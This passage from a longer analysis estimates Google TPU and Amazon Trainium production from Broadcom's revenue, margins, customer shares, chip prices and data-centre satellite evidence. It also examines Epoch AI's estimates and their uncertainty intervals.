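| 2024 | – | 1,451 | 522 | 214 | – | 2,187 | 728 |
| 1 January to 2 November 2025 | – | 96 | 128 | 2,050 | 80 | 2,355 | 2,168 |

The total for the three years is about 5.7 million TPUs, equivalent to 3.1 million H100s. Chips made in the first ten months of 2025 account for 42% of the units and 70% of the computing power.

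These counts follow from the revenue. With the mix in the table, the average price was about $3,630 in 2024 and $4,370 in 2025. Dividing Google's $7.25 billion (the middle of the range for fiscal 2024) by the 2024 price gives about 2 million TPUs. Dividing $12 billion by the 2025 price gives about 2.7 million for fiscal 2025. That fiscal year began in November 2024, so it includes two months that the table lists under 2024.

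### The January 2026 revision

Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes how the estimates were revised on 29 January 2026 after advice from experts. The new version assumed faster transitions between TPU generations. It started the v5e earlier, ended v5e production by the close of 2024 and gave the v5p a larger share of that year. The v6e started later than in the previous version but became the dominant chip by early 2025. Epoch AI also narrowed its margin range for recent years from 50–70% to 50–65%.

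The estimated number of TPUs rose by about 5%, but their combined computing power rose by 36%, because a dollar buys far more computing power in some generations than in others. The table shows this for $1 billion of spending at Epoch AI's median prices.

| Chip | Number of chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| TPU v5p | 167,000 | 77,000 |
| TPU v6e | 244,000 | 226,000 |
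| TPU v7 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

Moving $1 billion from the v5e to the v6e reduces the count by a third and triples the computing power. Other changes in the revision raised the count, including a lower margin. Lowering the midpoint of the margin range from 60% to 57.5% would by itself reduce prices and raise the count by about 6%.

Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing power by over a third between early January and February 2026 because it had received better advice about the mix. Broadcom's reported revenue did not change. The unit counts were much more stable, but only because the changes largely offset each other. Another revision could easily change them more.

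The number of H100 equivalents also depends on using the v6e's INT8 peak. If we used its FP8 peak instead, which is half as high, $1 billion of v6e chips would equal about 113,000 H100s, and the change from v5e to v6e would matter much less.

### A quarter worked from guidance

Broadcom usually forecasts its AI revenue for the quarter ahead, so an estimator can make a provisional TPU count before the results come out. For the second quarter of fiscal 2026, which ran from 2 February to 3 May, TrendForce reported a forecast of $10.7 billion. Broadcom expected networking to rise from about a third of AI revenue to 40%, which left 60% for XPUs. Epoch AI assumed that TPUs for Google would account for 85% of that:

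$10.7 billion × 0.60 × 0.85 ≈ $5.46 billion

The forecast was accurate, since the growth rate for the following quarter in Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026) implies about $10.8 billion.

If 70% of the chips were v7s at $12,000 and 30% were v6es at $4,100, the average price would be $9,630 and the count about 567,000. If the v7 price were $8,000 instead, the average would fall to $6,830 and the count would rise to about 799,000. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

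| Changed assumption | TPUs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567,000 | – |
| Networking is one third of AI revenue | 630,000 | +11% |
| Google's share of XPU revenue is 78% | 520,000 | −8% |
| v7 sells for $10,000 (cost $5,000, margin 50%) | 663,000 | +17% |
| v7 sells for $14,286 (cost $5,000, margin 65%) | 486,000 | −14% |
| v7 sells for $8,000 | 799,000 | +41% |
| Half the chips are v7s | 678,000 | +20% |
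| 90% of the chips are v7s | 487,000 | −14% |

The 78% is HSBC's estimate for 2026, so Epoch AI's use of a higher share for a quarter in that year is open to question. But the choice changes the result by only 8%, and the price of the v7 matters far more.

The mix between v6e and v7 has a large effect on the number of units but almost none on total computing power. If half the chips are v7s, the total is about 1.10 million H100 equivalents, and if 90% are, it is 1.07 million. The two generations give similar computing power per dollar, so assuming the wrong mix for this quarter would barely change an estimate of Google's total capacity. The same mistake would have caused a serious error in 2024, when Google was changing from the v5e to the v6e.

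### Why Epoch AI's figure is lower

Epoch AI entered the $5.46 billion in its model and estimated 441,000 TPUs for January to March 2026, made up of 310,000 v7s and 131,000 v6es. The 90% interval for the total is 261,000 to 628,000.

Part of the difference from 567,000 comes from the dates. The calendar quarter contains 32 days of Broadcom's first fiscal quarter and 58 days of its second. Tom's Hardware gives $8.4 billion of AI revenue for the first. Taking out a third for networking and again giving Google 85% of the rest leaves about $4.76 billion, or 494,000 chips at the same average price. Combining the two fiscal quarters gives:

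494,000 × 32/91 + 567,000 × 58/91 ≈ 535,000

That is still 94,000 more than Epoch AI's figure of 441,000. The chip mix cannot explain the remaining gap, because 310,000 out of 441,000 is also 70%. Epoch AI's model must have used lower spending or higher prices than this calculation. The gap would close if Google spent about $4.25 billion in the calendar quarter, rather than the $5.15 billion calculated above, or if the average price were about $11,700 rather than $9,630. Epoch AI does not say in its description of the estimate which input is responsible, so 441,000 may be too low.

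Even 535,000 would be a sharp fall from the 781,000 TPUs that Epoch AI estimated for July to September 2025. Almost all of the 2025 chips were v6es, and an Ironwood costs nearly three times as much as a v6e. By Epoch AI's own estimate of 441,000, the number of chips fell by 44% between the two quarters, but their total computing power rose by about 6%, from 796,000 to 844,000 H100 equivalents. Counting TPU units alone would make it look as if Google was buying less computing power.

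### What the interval covers

Epoch AI calculates its intervals with a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks values for Google's spending, the cost of each chip, Broadcom's margin and the production mix, each from a range that Epoch AI considers plausible, and calculates the number of chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for the component database, which uses the same technique, gives 10,000 runs. The median result is the estimate, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

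Most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. The one for early 2026 is wider, with a top 2.4 times its bottom. It is probably too wide, because its ends are the sums of the ends for the two chips:

232,000 + 29,000 = 261,000

399,000 + 229,000 = 628,000

Adding the ends of the two intervals is correct only if both counts are always low together or high together. A high margin lowers both counts, but a larger share of v7s means fewer v6es, so a low count of one often goes with a high count of the other. If the two counts varied independently, the interval would be roughly 313,000 to 573,000. The correct interval depends on how strongly shared inputs, such as the margin, move the counts together. Someone with the simulation's individual results could calculate it directly.

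An interval like this reflects only the uncertainty that the estimator built into the ranges. Epoch AI's range for the price of a v7 starts at $9,800, so the simulation never uses the rival price of $8,000 and cannot show how likely it is. At that price, the calculation above would give about 754,000 TPUs for the calendar quarter, well above the top of the interval.

The intervals also don't account for changes in what Broadcom's revenue includes. If XPU revenue includes finished racks, like those Anthropic is buying, the count would be too high in every run of the simulation. Epoch AI notes a related problem with its cost figures, which it will have to adjust now that companies other than Google buy TPUs at their own prices.

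Errors of this kind do not average out over time. If the true margin was 50% in every quarter and the estimator used 60%, every quarterly count would be 20% too low, and so would the three-year total. Mistakes about the timing of production can cancel out. If Epoch AI puts 50,000 chips in March that Broadcom shipped in April, one quarter is too high and the next is too low, but the total for the year is right. Annual totals are therefore safer to use than single quarters, but by less than they would be if the quarterly errors were independent.

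### Newer estimates and rival counts

In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Epoch AI's newest estimate, Somala and You put Broadcom's TPU shipments at roughly 800,000 chips in the third calendar quarter of 2026. That is about 65% more than in the second quarter, which implies second-quarter shipments of about 485,000. Computing power grew faster than the chip count, doubling to 2 million H100 equivalents, because the newer shipments included more powerful chips.

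Dividing 2 million by 800,000 gives 2.5 H100 equivalents per chip, slightly more than the 2.3 of an Ironwood (v7). Some of the chips may therefore be eighth-generation, though rounding could also explain the difference. The second quarter's average was about 2.1, consistent with a mix of roughly 80% v7s and 20% v6es.

The estimates for the first three quarters add up to about 1.7 million TPUs. Most analysts had expected a higher rate for the year. According to Mint, UBS forecast in February that Broadcom would ship around 3.7 million TPUs in 2026 and more than 5 million in 2027. Peddie reports in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that production forecasts for 2026 had risen from about 2 million to about 4 million, with 5 million expected in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. An expert interviewed for Third Bridge's *Google* expected Google to deploy only 2 to 3 million in 2026 and 3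 to 4 million in 2027.

By Epoch AI's figures, Broadcom would have to ship about 2 million TPUs in the last quarter of 2026, two and a half times as many as in the third, to match UBS's figure for the year. If shipments instead grow by another 65%, Broadcom would ship 1.3 million that quarter and about 3 million over the year, the top of Third Bridge's range.

The forecasts also count different things. UBS counts Broadcom's shipments, Peddie counts production, and Third Bridge's expert referred to deployment by Google, which comes later and may leave out chips that Anthropic installs elsewhere. Epoch AI's newest figure covers only Broadcom's TPUs, so any that MediaTek supplies would be additional.

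UBS's own estimates are hard to reconcile with a high price per TPU. UBS expected Broadcom to earn about $60 billion from AI in 2026. If XPUs account for 60–70% of that, XPU revenue from all customers would be $36 billion to $42 billion. At $10,500 each, 3.7 million TPUs would cost Google and other buyers about $39 billion, nearly all of that revenue. At $15,000 each, they would cost $55.5 billion, far more than the total XPU revenue. Either the average price is near the bottom of UBS's range, XPUs bring in a larger share of AI revenue, or Broadcom will ship fewer than 3.7 million TPUs.

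## Separating customers and chips in the design partners' accounts

Estimating TPU numbers from Broadcom's revenue was easiest when Google and Meta were its two large buyers of custom chips, because an estimator could subtract Meta's spending and attribute the rest to Google. This method stopped working in 2026, when Broadcom also began selling TPUs to Anthropic and shipping a chip for OpenAI. MediaTek also took over part of the TPU line, so Broadcom's accounts no longer cover every new TPU.

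### Broadcom's quarter to 2 August 2026

Broadcom (2026) reported $16.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for its third fiscal quarter, 54% more than in the previous quarter and more than three times as much as a year earlier. It forecast $21.7 billion for the quarter ending 1 November. Broadcom (2026) has scheduled that quarter's results for 9 December 2026.

The $16.7 billion in AI sales is part of total chip sales of $20.8 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*, gives $16.7 billion as the sales of the whole semiconductor unit, but adding his $8.75 billion for software makes about $25.5 billion, which is $4.1 billion short of the company total in the same article. An estimator who took his figure and then removed the non-AI fifth of chip sales would start the count 20% too low.

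Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that XPUs made up 73% of AI revenue, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. That is well above their share in the two previous quarters. In June, Tan had said that networking's share would not go much above 40% and that around 30% was more normal, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

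| Fiscal quarter ending | AI revenue | XPU share | XPU revenue | Networking revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | $8.4 billion | about 67% | $5.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 3 May 2026 | $10.8 billion | just over 60% | $6.5 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 2 August 2026 | $16.7 billion | 73% | $12.2 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 1 November 2026 (forecast) | $21.7 billion | – | – | – |

AI revenue rose by $5.9 billion between the second and third quarters, and about $5.7 billion of that came from XPUs. XPU revenue grew by 88%, while total AI revenue grew by little more than half. Applying the second quarter's 60% XPU share to third-quarter AI revenue would have put XPU revenue at $10 billion, which is 18% too low.

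The 73% share is consistent with Broadcom's other figures. A year earlier, AI revenue was about $5.2 billion, and XPUs were 65% of it, or $3.4 billion. XPU revenue therefore grew by a factor of 3.6 to reach $12.2 billion, and Tan said XPU shipments had grown by more than 3.5 times.

### Google's share and the TPU share

In June, Tan spoke of six core customers for XPUs. The table combines his remarks from June with those from September, as Constellation Research and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) report them.

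| Customer | Chip | Quarter to 2 August 2026 | Orders and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ironwood, TPU 8i | Ironwood in high volume, first production 8i chips | Long-term agreement of April 2026, value undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Ironwood | High volume | 1 gigawatt in 2026, 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i in 2027 |
| OpenAI | Jalapeno | First shipments | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 |
| Meta | MTIA | No shipments mentioned, production shipments expected the next quarter | 1 gigawatt ordered, with deliveries from the second half of 2027 |
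| Two unnamed customers | Custom chips | None expected before late 2026 | $6 billion of purchase orders by June |

Tan did not say how much each customer paid, so Google's share of XPU revenue is still a guess. It is harder to guess than in 2025 because Anthropic now buys the same chip. In June, an analyst suggested that Broadcom was only guaranteeing Anthropic's deal. Tan corrected him: "We were the ones providing the chips to Anthropic." If Anthropic or its financiers pay Broadcom, the purchase will not appear in Google's capital expenditure, so growth in that expenditure can no longer be used to estimate total TPU sales.

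An estimator counting TPUs can avoid the problem by using TPUs' share of XPU revenue, whoever buys them. That share was probably high in the quarter to August, because OpenAI's chip had only begun to ship, Tan expected Meta's production shipments in the next quarter, and the two unnamed customers had not started. Some revenue may have come from older Meta chips or from early work for new customers, so a reasonable central guess for the TPU share is about 90%, with a range of 80% to 100%.

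The difference between the TPU share and Google's share will grow. Tan expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027 and 2028, which would put Google's share below half. He also expects OpenAI to become the second largest once it deploys more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeno and its successor. Google would then be third at best, with no more than a third of sales. Anyone still using the 85% that Epoch AI assumed for early 2026 would then overstate Google's purchases by a factor of at least 2.5.

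### What the price of an XPU includes

Dividing revenue by a chip price gives a chip count only if the revenue comes from chips. Broadcom's plans for selling complete systems, such as racks, changed. In December 2025, analysts asked how these sales would affect its profits, and StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* summarises the answer as a lower gross margin but more operating profit. When an analyst raised the subject again in June 2026, Tan replied, "No rack. It's all chips," and the finance chief, Kirsten Spears, confirmed this.

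This answer removes the largest known source of overcounting for 2026. If Anthropic's racks had gone through Broadcom's accounts, each of its TPUs would have been counted about twice. But the answer covers only what Broadcom sells. Another company may assemble the racks and charge for them, so a contract value reported in the press can still include much more than Broadcom's revenue.

The financing of Anthropic's chips shows how large that difference can be. Broadcom has set up a scheme with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone that pays for chips on behalf of AI developers. According to CRN, the first $35 billion closed in June, for Anthropic's 1-gigawatt deployment. At $12,000 each, that would buy 2.9 million Ironwoods. One gigawatt would then provide 343 watts per chip, including cooling and a share of the host computers, which is implausibly little for a chip of this size. Most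 of the money must be for something other than TPU modules, or for later purchases.

Memory is a more serious uncertainty. CRN writes that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers. If Google and Anthropic bought the HBM themselves, Broadcom's price would leave out the most expensive part of the chip. An Ironwood that costs $5,000 to make, including $2,900 for memory, would cost Broadcom about $2,100. At a 60% margin, Broadcom would sell it for about $5,300 instead of $12,000, and the same revenue would represent more than twice as many chips.

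The June transcript, however, suggests that Broadcom buys the HBM. A UBS analyst asked about wafers and HBM, and Tan answered that Broadcom had secured "supply of the types you mentioned" for 2026 and 2027. CRN's sentence comes in a passage about how a memory shortage might delay customers' deployments, so it may refer to the ordinary memory in their servers. Broadcom is probably the buyer, but a contract or a direct answer from the company would help an estimator more than any refinement of the chip mix.

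Broadcom's margin guidance in June provides some new evidence about prices. Spears said the chip business had a gross margin of about 70% in the quarter to May, so its $15 billion of sales cost about $4.5 billion to produce. For the next quarter she forecast a margin of 74% on company revenue of $29.4 billion, which implies production costs of $7.6 billion. If software kept its 93% margin, it accounted for $0.6 billion of that, leaving $7 billion as the cost of $20.5 billion of chips, a margin of only 66%.

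The decline in the company's margin had to come from within the chip business, where sales of XPUs were growing fastest. Spears attributed it to a shift from software to chips, but software's share of revenue was due to fall only from 32% to 30%. Even with that shift, the company's margin would have stayed at 77% if chip margins were 70%. Spears also said that TPUs have lower margins and that networking chips have "very rich" ones.

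If XPUs cost *a* cents per dollar of sales in both quarters and all other chips cost *b* cents, two equations give both numbers. They use Broadcom's forecast of $16 billion in AI revenue for the third quarter, with XPUs at 73%, and amounts in billions of dollars:

6.5 × a/100 + 8.5 × b/100 = 4.5

11.7 × a/100 + 8.8 × b/100 = 7.0

Solving for the two costs gives about 47 cents per dollar of revenue for XPUs and 17 cents for the rest, or margins of 53% and 83%. Rounding in the two published margins alone could put the XPU margin anywhere from 48% to 57%. An average of 83% for everything else also looks high, because Spears put part of the wireless business among the low-margin products. XPU margins may have fallen between the two quarters, or the guidance may have been cautious. Even so, the calculation supports the lower half of Epoch AI's range of 50–65%. At a 53% margin, an Ironwood that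 costs $5,000 to make would sell for about $10,600, so the same revenue would represent 13% more chips than at a price of $12,000.

### How many TPUs the $16.7 billion could represent

Before the September call, an estimator might have assumed that XPUs made up 60–67% of AI revenue, that Google accounted for 60–85% of XPU revenue, and that an Ironwood sold for $9,800 to $14,700. Taking all the low-count assumptions together, and then all the high-count ones, gives:

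$16.7 billion × 0.60 × 0.60 ÷ $14,700 ≈ 409,000

$16.7 billion × 0.67 × 0.85 ÷ $9,800 ≈ 970,000

Price contributes most to the width of this range, because its highest value is 1.5 times its lowest, compared with 1.4 times for Google's share and 1.1 times for the XPU share. The stated 73% is outside the range assumed for the XPU share. Using 73% changes the low and high estimates to 498,000 and 1.06 million.

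Those figures are for Google alone. For all TPUs, the central guess of 90% gives:

$16.7 billion × 0.73 × 0.90 ÷ $12,000 ≈ 914,000

| Changed assumption | TPUs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 914,000 | – |
| TPUs are 80% of XPU revenue | 813,000 | −11% |
| TPUs are all of XPU revenue | 1,016,000 | +11% |
| Average price is $9,800 | 1,120,000 | +22% |
| Average price is $14,700 | 746,000 | −18% |
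| One chip in ten is a v6e at $4,100 | 979,000 | +7% |
| Customers buy the HBM, price is $5,300 | 2,070,000 | +126% |

If Broadcom supplies the memory, the full range is about 660,000 to 1.24 million. The top of the range is 1.9 times the bottom, down from 2.4 times under the assumptions made before the call. Narrowing it further depends mostly on a better estimate of the price.

Epoch AI estimates roughly 800,000 Broadcom TPUs for the calendar quarter from July to September, which includes 33 days of the fiscal quarter above and 59 days of the next one. With the forecast of $21.7 billion, AI revenue for the calendar quarter comes to about $20.1 billion. If the other assumptions stay the same, that revenue corresponds to 1.1 million TPUs, more than a third above Epoch AI's figure. The two figures would match if TPUs cost an average of $16,500, or if they made up only 65% of XPU revenue. They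 would also match with less extreme changes to both assumptions, such as a price of $14,000 and a TPU share of 76%. As in the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI's count may be somewhat low.

The next quarter's revenue could rise sharply without any increase in the number of TPUs. Tan expects high-volume shipments of the TPU 8i, which has 96 gigabytes more memory than Ironwood. At $15 per gigabyte and a 60% margin, the extra memory alone adds $3,600 to the price and brings it to about $15,600. If half the TPUs were 8i chips, the average price would be $13,800. Suppose also that OpenAI and Meta take a larger part of the sales, leaving 80% for TPUs:

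$21.7 billion × 0.73 × 0.80 ÷ $13,800 ≈ 918,000

Revenue would have grown by 30% and the TPU count by less than 1%. Computing power would still have risen, since an 8i equals more H100 equivalents than an Ironwood.

### Costs, orders and gigawatts

Broadcom's product costs also set an upper limit on the number of TPUs it sold, without any assumption about its margin. Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives the cost of all products sold in the quarter to 3 May as $4.67 billion. If that had all been spent on Ironwoods at $5,000 each, Broadcom could have sold 933,000. The real number must be much lower, because the same cost covers networking, wireless and storage chips. The revenue method gave 567,000 TPUs for that quarter, a mix of v7s and cheaper v6es that would have cost about $2.3 billion to make, or half the total.

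The filing also shows that Broadcom recognises most product revenue when title passes in Penang, Malaysia, before anyone has mounted the chips in a rack. Broadcom assigned 83% of product revenue to Asia Pacific in that quarter, but the region depends on where the goods go next, which is often a contract manufacturer, so the regional table does not show where the chips run. The delay before deployment can be long. Tan said in September that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" but worried whether customers would deploy the chips on time.

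Order values are a less direct measure of chip counts, and they can overlap. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic had placed a $10 billion TPU order and that a fifth customer had ordered $1 billion of custom chips for delivery in late 2026. In June, Tan mentioned $6 billion of purchase orders from the two unnamed customers, which may include that $1 billion. He also reported more than $30 billion of new AI orders in a quarter when Broadcom shipped $10.8 billion. Customers had placed some of those orders years ahead because they also have to arrange power and buildings.

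In context, Tan's $6 billion covers only the last two of Broadcom's customers, but the AI-generated summary in the published transcript applies it to all of them together. Anyone who used the summary would conclude that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had ordered almost nothing.

The 10-Q also reports a larger figure, $164.6 billion of firmly committed future revenue, of which Broadcom expects to recognise about 30% within twelve months. This includes multi-year software contracts as well as a long-term contract for custom accelerators, so dividing it by a chip price would not give a meaningful chip count. Future chip sales could also exceed this figure, because it covers only certain multi-year contracts.

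Tan often describes demand in gigawatts, but his figures imply different revenue per gigawatt. This makes gigawatts harder to convert into chips than they seem, even though a chip draws a known amount of power. In June he expected to ship about 10 gigawatts in 2027 for more than $100 billion, or at least $10 billion per gigawatt. An analyst pointed out that he had previously spoken of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. In September he forecast about $350 billion of AI chips over two years and referred to 30 gigawatts, which comes to $11.7 billion per gigawatt. If 73% of the money goes to XPUs at $12,000 each, one gigawatt would mean 608,000 chips at $10 billion per gigawatt and 1.2 million at $20 billion.

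The conversion from gigawatts to chips will also change. On a June call, Tan told one analyst that the dollar content of a gigawatt was relatively stable, and later told another that it would increase with each generation. In both answers he assumed that individual chips are becoming more expensive and using more power, so a gigawatt in 2028 will probably contain fewer chips than one in 2026.

### When two companies supply one chip family

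In September, Tan contradicted press reports that Broadcom was the design partner for the TPU 8t training chip and MediaTek for the 8i inference chip. He said Broadcom had begun production shipments of the 8i and was ahead of MediaTek's 8t, although work on the 8t had started earlier.

Tan's account is the more reliable one. He has an interest in presenting a competitor as late, but no reason to misstate which chip his own company ships. He also said that the new Broadcom chip had more memory and bandwidth than Ironwood, which matches Google's specifications for the 8i but not for the 8t, which has less bandwidth than Ironwood. On his account, MediaTek's reported request for seven times its previous packaging capacity would now suggest a rise in training TPUs.

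Broadcom's revenue can be used to count Ironwood and 8i chips, but it contains no information about 8t chips. Once the 8t ships in volume, a count based on Broadcom's accounts will be a minimum for the TPU family. Tan seems to accept sharing Google's business. When asked about the long-term agreement with Google, he said that Google had committed to "a very substantial dollar amount" and that he expected it to use other suppliers too.

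Adding a count from MediaTek's accounts can include the same chip twice, because if one company designed part of a chip and another delivered it, both would have revenue from it. The safest method is to choose one step for the whole TPU family, such as delivery of the finished package, and to count each generation only in the accounts of the company that performs that step. For now, that company is Broadcom for Ironwood and the 8i, and MediaTek for the 8t.

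MediaTek's total revenue is a poor substitute for a TPU figure because the company mainly sells chips for phones and other consumer devices. A new phone processor could raise its sales as much as a delivery to Google. Counting TPUs would require MediaTek's revenue from data-centre chips alone, the share that was for design work, and a price for the 8t. The Ironwood price is unsuitable because the 8t has a different amount of memory and possibly a supplier with a different margin.

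### Marvell, Alchip and Annapurna

Amazon's spending on Trainium at Annapurna Labs, its own design house, appears only in Amazon's accounts. The outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, publish accounts, but their contracts with Amazon are private. The terms matter because a design partner can earn money in several ways.

A design partner may charge a one-off fee for engineering work, whether or not the chip goes into production. It may license a ready-made circuit, such as the part that sends data off the chip, for a small sum per unit. It may also buy the wafers and packaging and resell finished chips, as Broadcom does with TPUs. Its revenue includes most of the chip's price only in this last case. If Amazon buys the memory itself, the partner's sales would not include the memory's price, even if the partner delivers the chips.

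Marvell has also worked on Microsoft's Maia, so its custom-chip revenue combines different customers as well as different types of payment. In an invented example, a partner has $1 billion of custom-chip revenue, $600 million of it from Trainium, and earns $800 per Trainium chip, so the correct count is 750,000 chips. Attributing all the revenue to Trainium gives 1.25 million. If the estimator separates the customers correctly but divides by the $4,000 that SemiAnalysis estimates a Trainium2 costs Amazon, the result is 150,000. Making both mistakes gives 250,000, because the first raises the count and the second lowers it.

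Counting design fees as chip sales inflates the estimate of chips produced. In the same example, a $100 million fee for designing a future generation would add 125,000 nonexistent chips to the count. This error is most likely just before a new generation, when engineering work peaks and production of the old chip may be falling.

Trends in Trainium output are also hard to read from the partners' accounts. If Amazon moved work from one partner to the other between chip generations, the first partner's revenue could fall while Trainium output rose. An estimator should therefore follow both companies and treat a change at only one as a possible change of supplier. Amazon's own statements are a much better basis for a Trainium count.

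### Monthly revenue from Taiwan

Taiwan requires listed companies, including Alchip, MediaTek and many AI server assemblers, to publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month. Their May revenue was available by 10 June 2026, while Broadcom reported its May-to-July quarter on 2 September. Monthly figures can therefore show the start of a rise in output almost three months earlier.

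Monthly totals are weak evidence for chip quantities because they aren't broken down by customer or product, and a single large delivery can make them jump from one month to the next. Deliveries just before the end of a quarter or after a holiday cause similar jumps. Adding three months together removes some of this noise but loses much of the advantage of having figures early.

Server makers' revenue also depends on who buys the chips. A manufacturer may buy them and resell them inside the rack, or the customer may supply them and pay only for the assembly. Suppose a rack holds 32 TPUs worth $12,000 each, and the manufacturer charges $100,000 for everything else. Its revenue is $484,000 if it buys the chips and $100,000 if Google supplies them. A change of contract could therefore multiply reported revenue nearly fivefold without any increase in the number of TPUs. Most server makers also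 assemble Nvidia systems, whose sales could hide any change in the much smaller flow of in-house chips.

Broadcom's inventory is a comparable signal, published less often but more directly tied to the TPU. Its value rose from $2.27 billion on 2 November 2025 to $4.33 billion on 3 May 2026. The increase would pay for the parts and manufacturing of about 410,000 Ironwoods, though some of it was surely for networking chips and other products. Inventory also grew relative to sales, from 68 to 86 days' worth in the second quarter alone, which Spears said was in anticipation of faster AI growth. XPU revenue rose by 88% in the following quarter.

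The signal correctly indicated the direction but gave little advance notice, because Broadcom forecast $16 billion of AI revenue on the same call. Inventory and monthly revenue are most useful where a company gives no such forecast. They can help an estimator decide whether to place a new chip's first deliveries in one quarter or the next.

### When revenue gives a count, a limit or a direction

| What the estimator has | What it gives | Example |
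|---|---|---|
| Revenue from finished chips, a stated XPU share, few other customers and a price range | A count with a range | 660,000 to 1.24 million Broadcom TPUs in the quarter to 2 August 2026 |
| XPU revenue for all customers and the lowest plausible price | An upper limit for each customer | At most 1.24 million for Google in that quarter |
| Accounts of one supplier out of several | A lower limit for the chip family, if the count itself is sound | Broadcom's TPUs once MediaTek ships the 8t in volume |
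| Revenue that mixes customers, design fees and parts of chips | A direction | Marvell's custom-chip revenue |
| Orders, gigawatts, inventory or monthly sales | A direction and a rough date | Broadcom's inventory in May 2026 |

The limits depend on the price as much as the counts do. If Google bought its own HBM, 1.24 million would no longer be an upper limit, because Broadcom's price would be far below $9,800.

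Even if the customer split is unknown, Broadcom's revenue forecast can be used to estimate an upper limit on Google's TPU purchases from the company. Broadcom expects about $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027. If XPUs make up 70% of it, they will bring in about $80 billion, and Google will account for less than half of that if Anthropic is the larger customer, as Tan expects. At $12,000 a chip, Google could buy at most about 3.4 million TPUs from Broadcom that year. At the $15,600 estimated above for an 8i, the limit would be about 2.6 million. These limits exclude MediaTek's chips and any TPUs that Anthropic buys for itself.

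## Counting Trainium from Amazon's statements and its data centres

Trainium2 offers the best available test of how well outsiders can count an in-house chip, because Amazon has published a figure for it, while outsiders have no official total for TPUs. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, using evidence from two large data-centre campuses. In its results of 5 February, Amazon (2026) stated that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI cut its estimate to about 1.4 million on 23 March.

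The first estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8. Correcting it removed 1.1 million chips, or about 720,000 H100 equivalents, roughly the computing power of all the TPUs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2024.

### From a satellite image to a chip count

Epoch AI counted Trainium chips by site because the financial accounts of Marvell and Alchip, Amazon's outside design partners, are of little use for this. It worked out how much power each data centre can use and divided that by the power each chip needs.

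The estimator finds the site from company announcements, building permits or local news, then compares satellite images from several dates to see which buildings are finished. The images usually show cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, but not the chips. Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, so the cooling capacity limits how much power the servers can use. The estimator counts the cooling units, finds or guesses how much heat each can remove, and subtracts the spares. The estimator can also use substations and permits for backup generators to make a second estimate of the same power.

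Suppose a building has 100 cooling units, 20 of them spares, and each can remove 1.5 megawatts of heat (all the numbers in this example are invented). The servers use 80% of the working units' capacity, and each chip needs 800 watts, including its share of host processors and network equipment. The building then holds:

80 × 1.5 megawatts × 0.80 ÷ 800 watts = 120,000 chips

If each chip needed 1,000 watts, the count would be 96,000. If none of the cooling units were spares and the servers used all the capacity, it would be 187,500. Counts from the same image can therefore differ by a factor of almost two.

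An image also doesn't show which chips are inside or whether the racks are full. The owner has to install cooling before switching on the servers, so a building can look finished months before all its chips arrive. If Amazon confirms the type of chip and gives a count for one date, though, the estimator can calculate chips per finished building and track construction in later images.

Epoch AI's 80% intervals for its data-centre estimates generally extend by a factor of 1.5 in each direction. For a 90% interval, the factor is about 1.7.

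The method works only for a site where the type of chip is known. The Free Press Journal's *Amazon Web Services Launches Next-Gen Trainium 3 AI Chip With 4x Performance* (2025) reports AWS chief executive Matt Garman as saying in December 2025 that the company had added 3.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a year. At the invented figure of 800 watts per chip, that capacity could power 4.75 million Trainium2 chips, over four times as many as Amazon received in 2025. Much of it must have been for Nvidia GPUs and ordinary servers.

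Power contracts are even harder to convert into chip counts. In its April 2026 results, Amazon (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed to about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and that Anthropic would secure up to 5 gigawatts. The Anthropic agreement covers future generations of Trainium, whose power draw outsiders don't yet know. An inventory should list both commitments as projections.

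### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is a group of Amazon data centres where Anthropic trains its Claude models. Epoch AI tracks two of the campuses, at New Carlisle in Indiana and Madison in Mississippi. It used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that the two campuses had about 1 million Trainium2 chips online in total at the end of 2025. Amazon has confirmed the chip type only for New Carlisle.

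To get from the two campuses to all Trainium2 chips, Epoch AI divides by two shares:

All Trainium2 = chips at the two campuses ÷ their share of Anthropic's Trainium2 ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2

Epoch AI gives only ranges for the shares, so the table uses their midpoints as central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 714,000 chips | 500,000 to 1 million | Satellite data; Amazon confirmed "nearly" 500,000 by October 2025 and planned 1 million by the end of the year |
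| Madison | 320,000 chips | 190,000 to 540,000 | Epoch AI's data-centre estimate |
| Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 | 77.5% | 70% to 85% | SemiAnalysis's estimate of Anthropic's earlier capacity |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 | 75% | 60% to 90% | Rough guess from revenue growth and analysts' reports |

The 85% limit comes from a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025 was about 15% of its year-end capacity. Most of that early capacity was in use before the two campuses opened. If some of it was Trainium1, Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 would be above 85%, but Epoch AI knows of no report that Anthropic used Trainium1.

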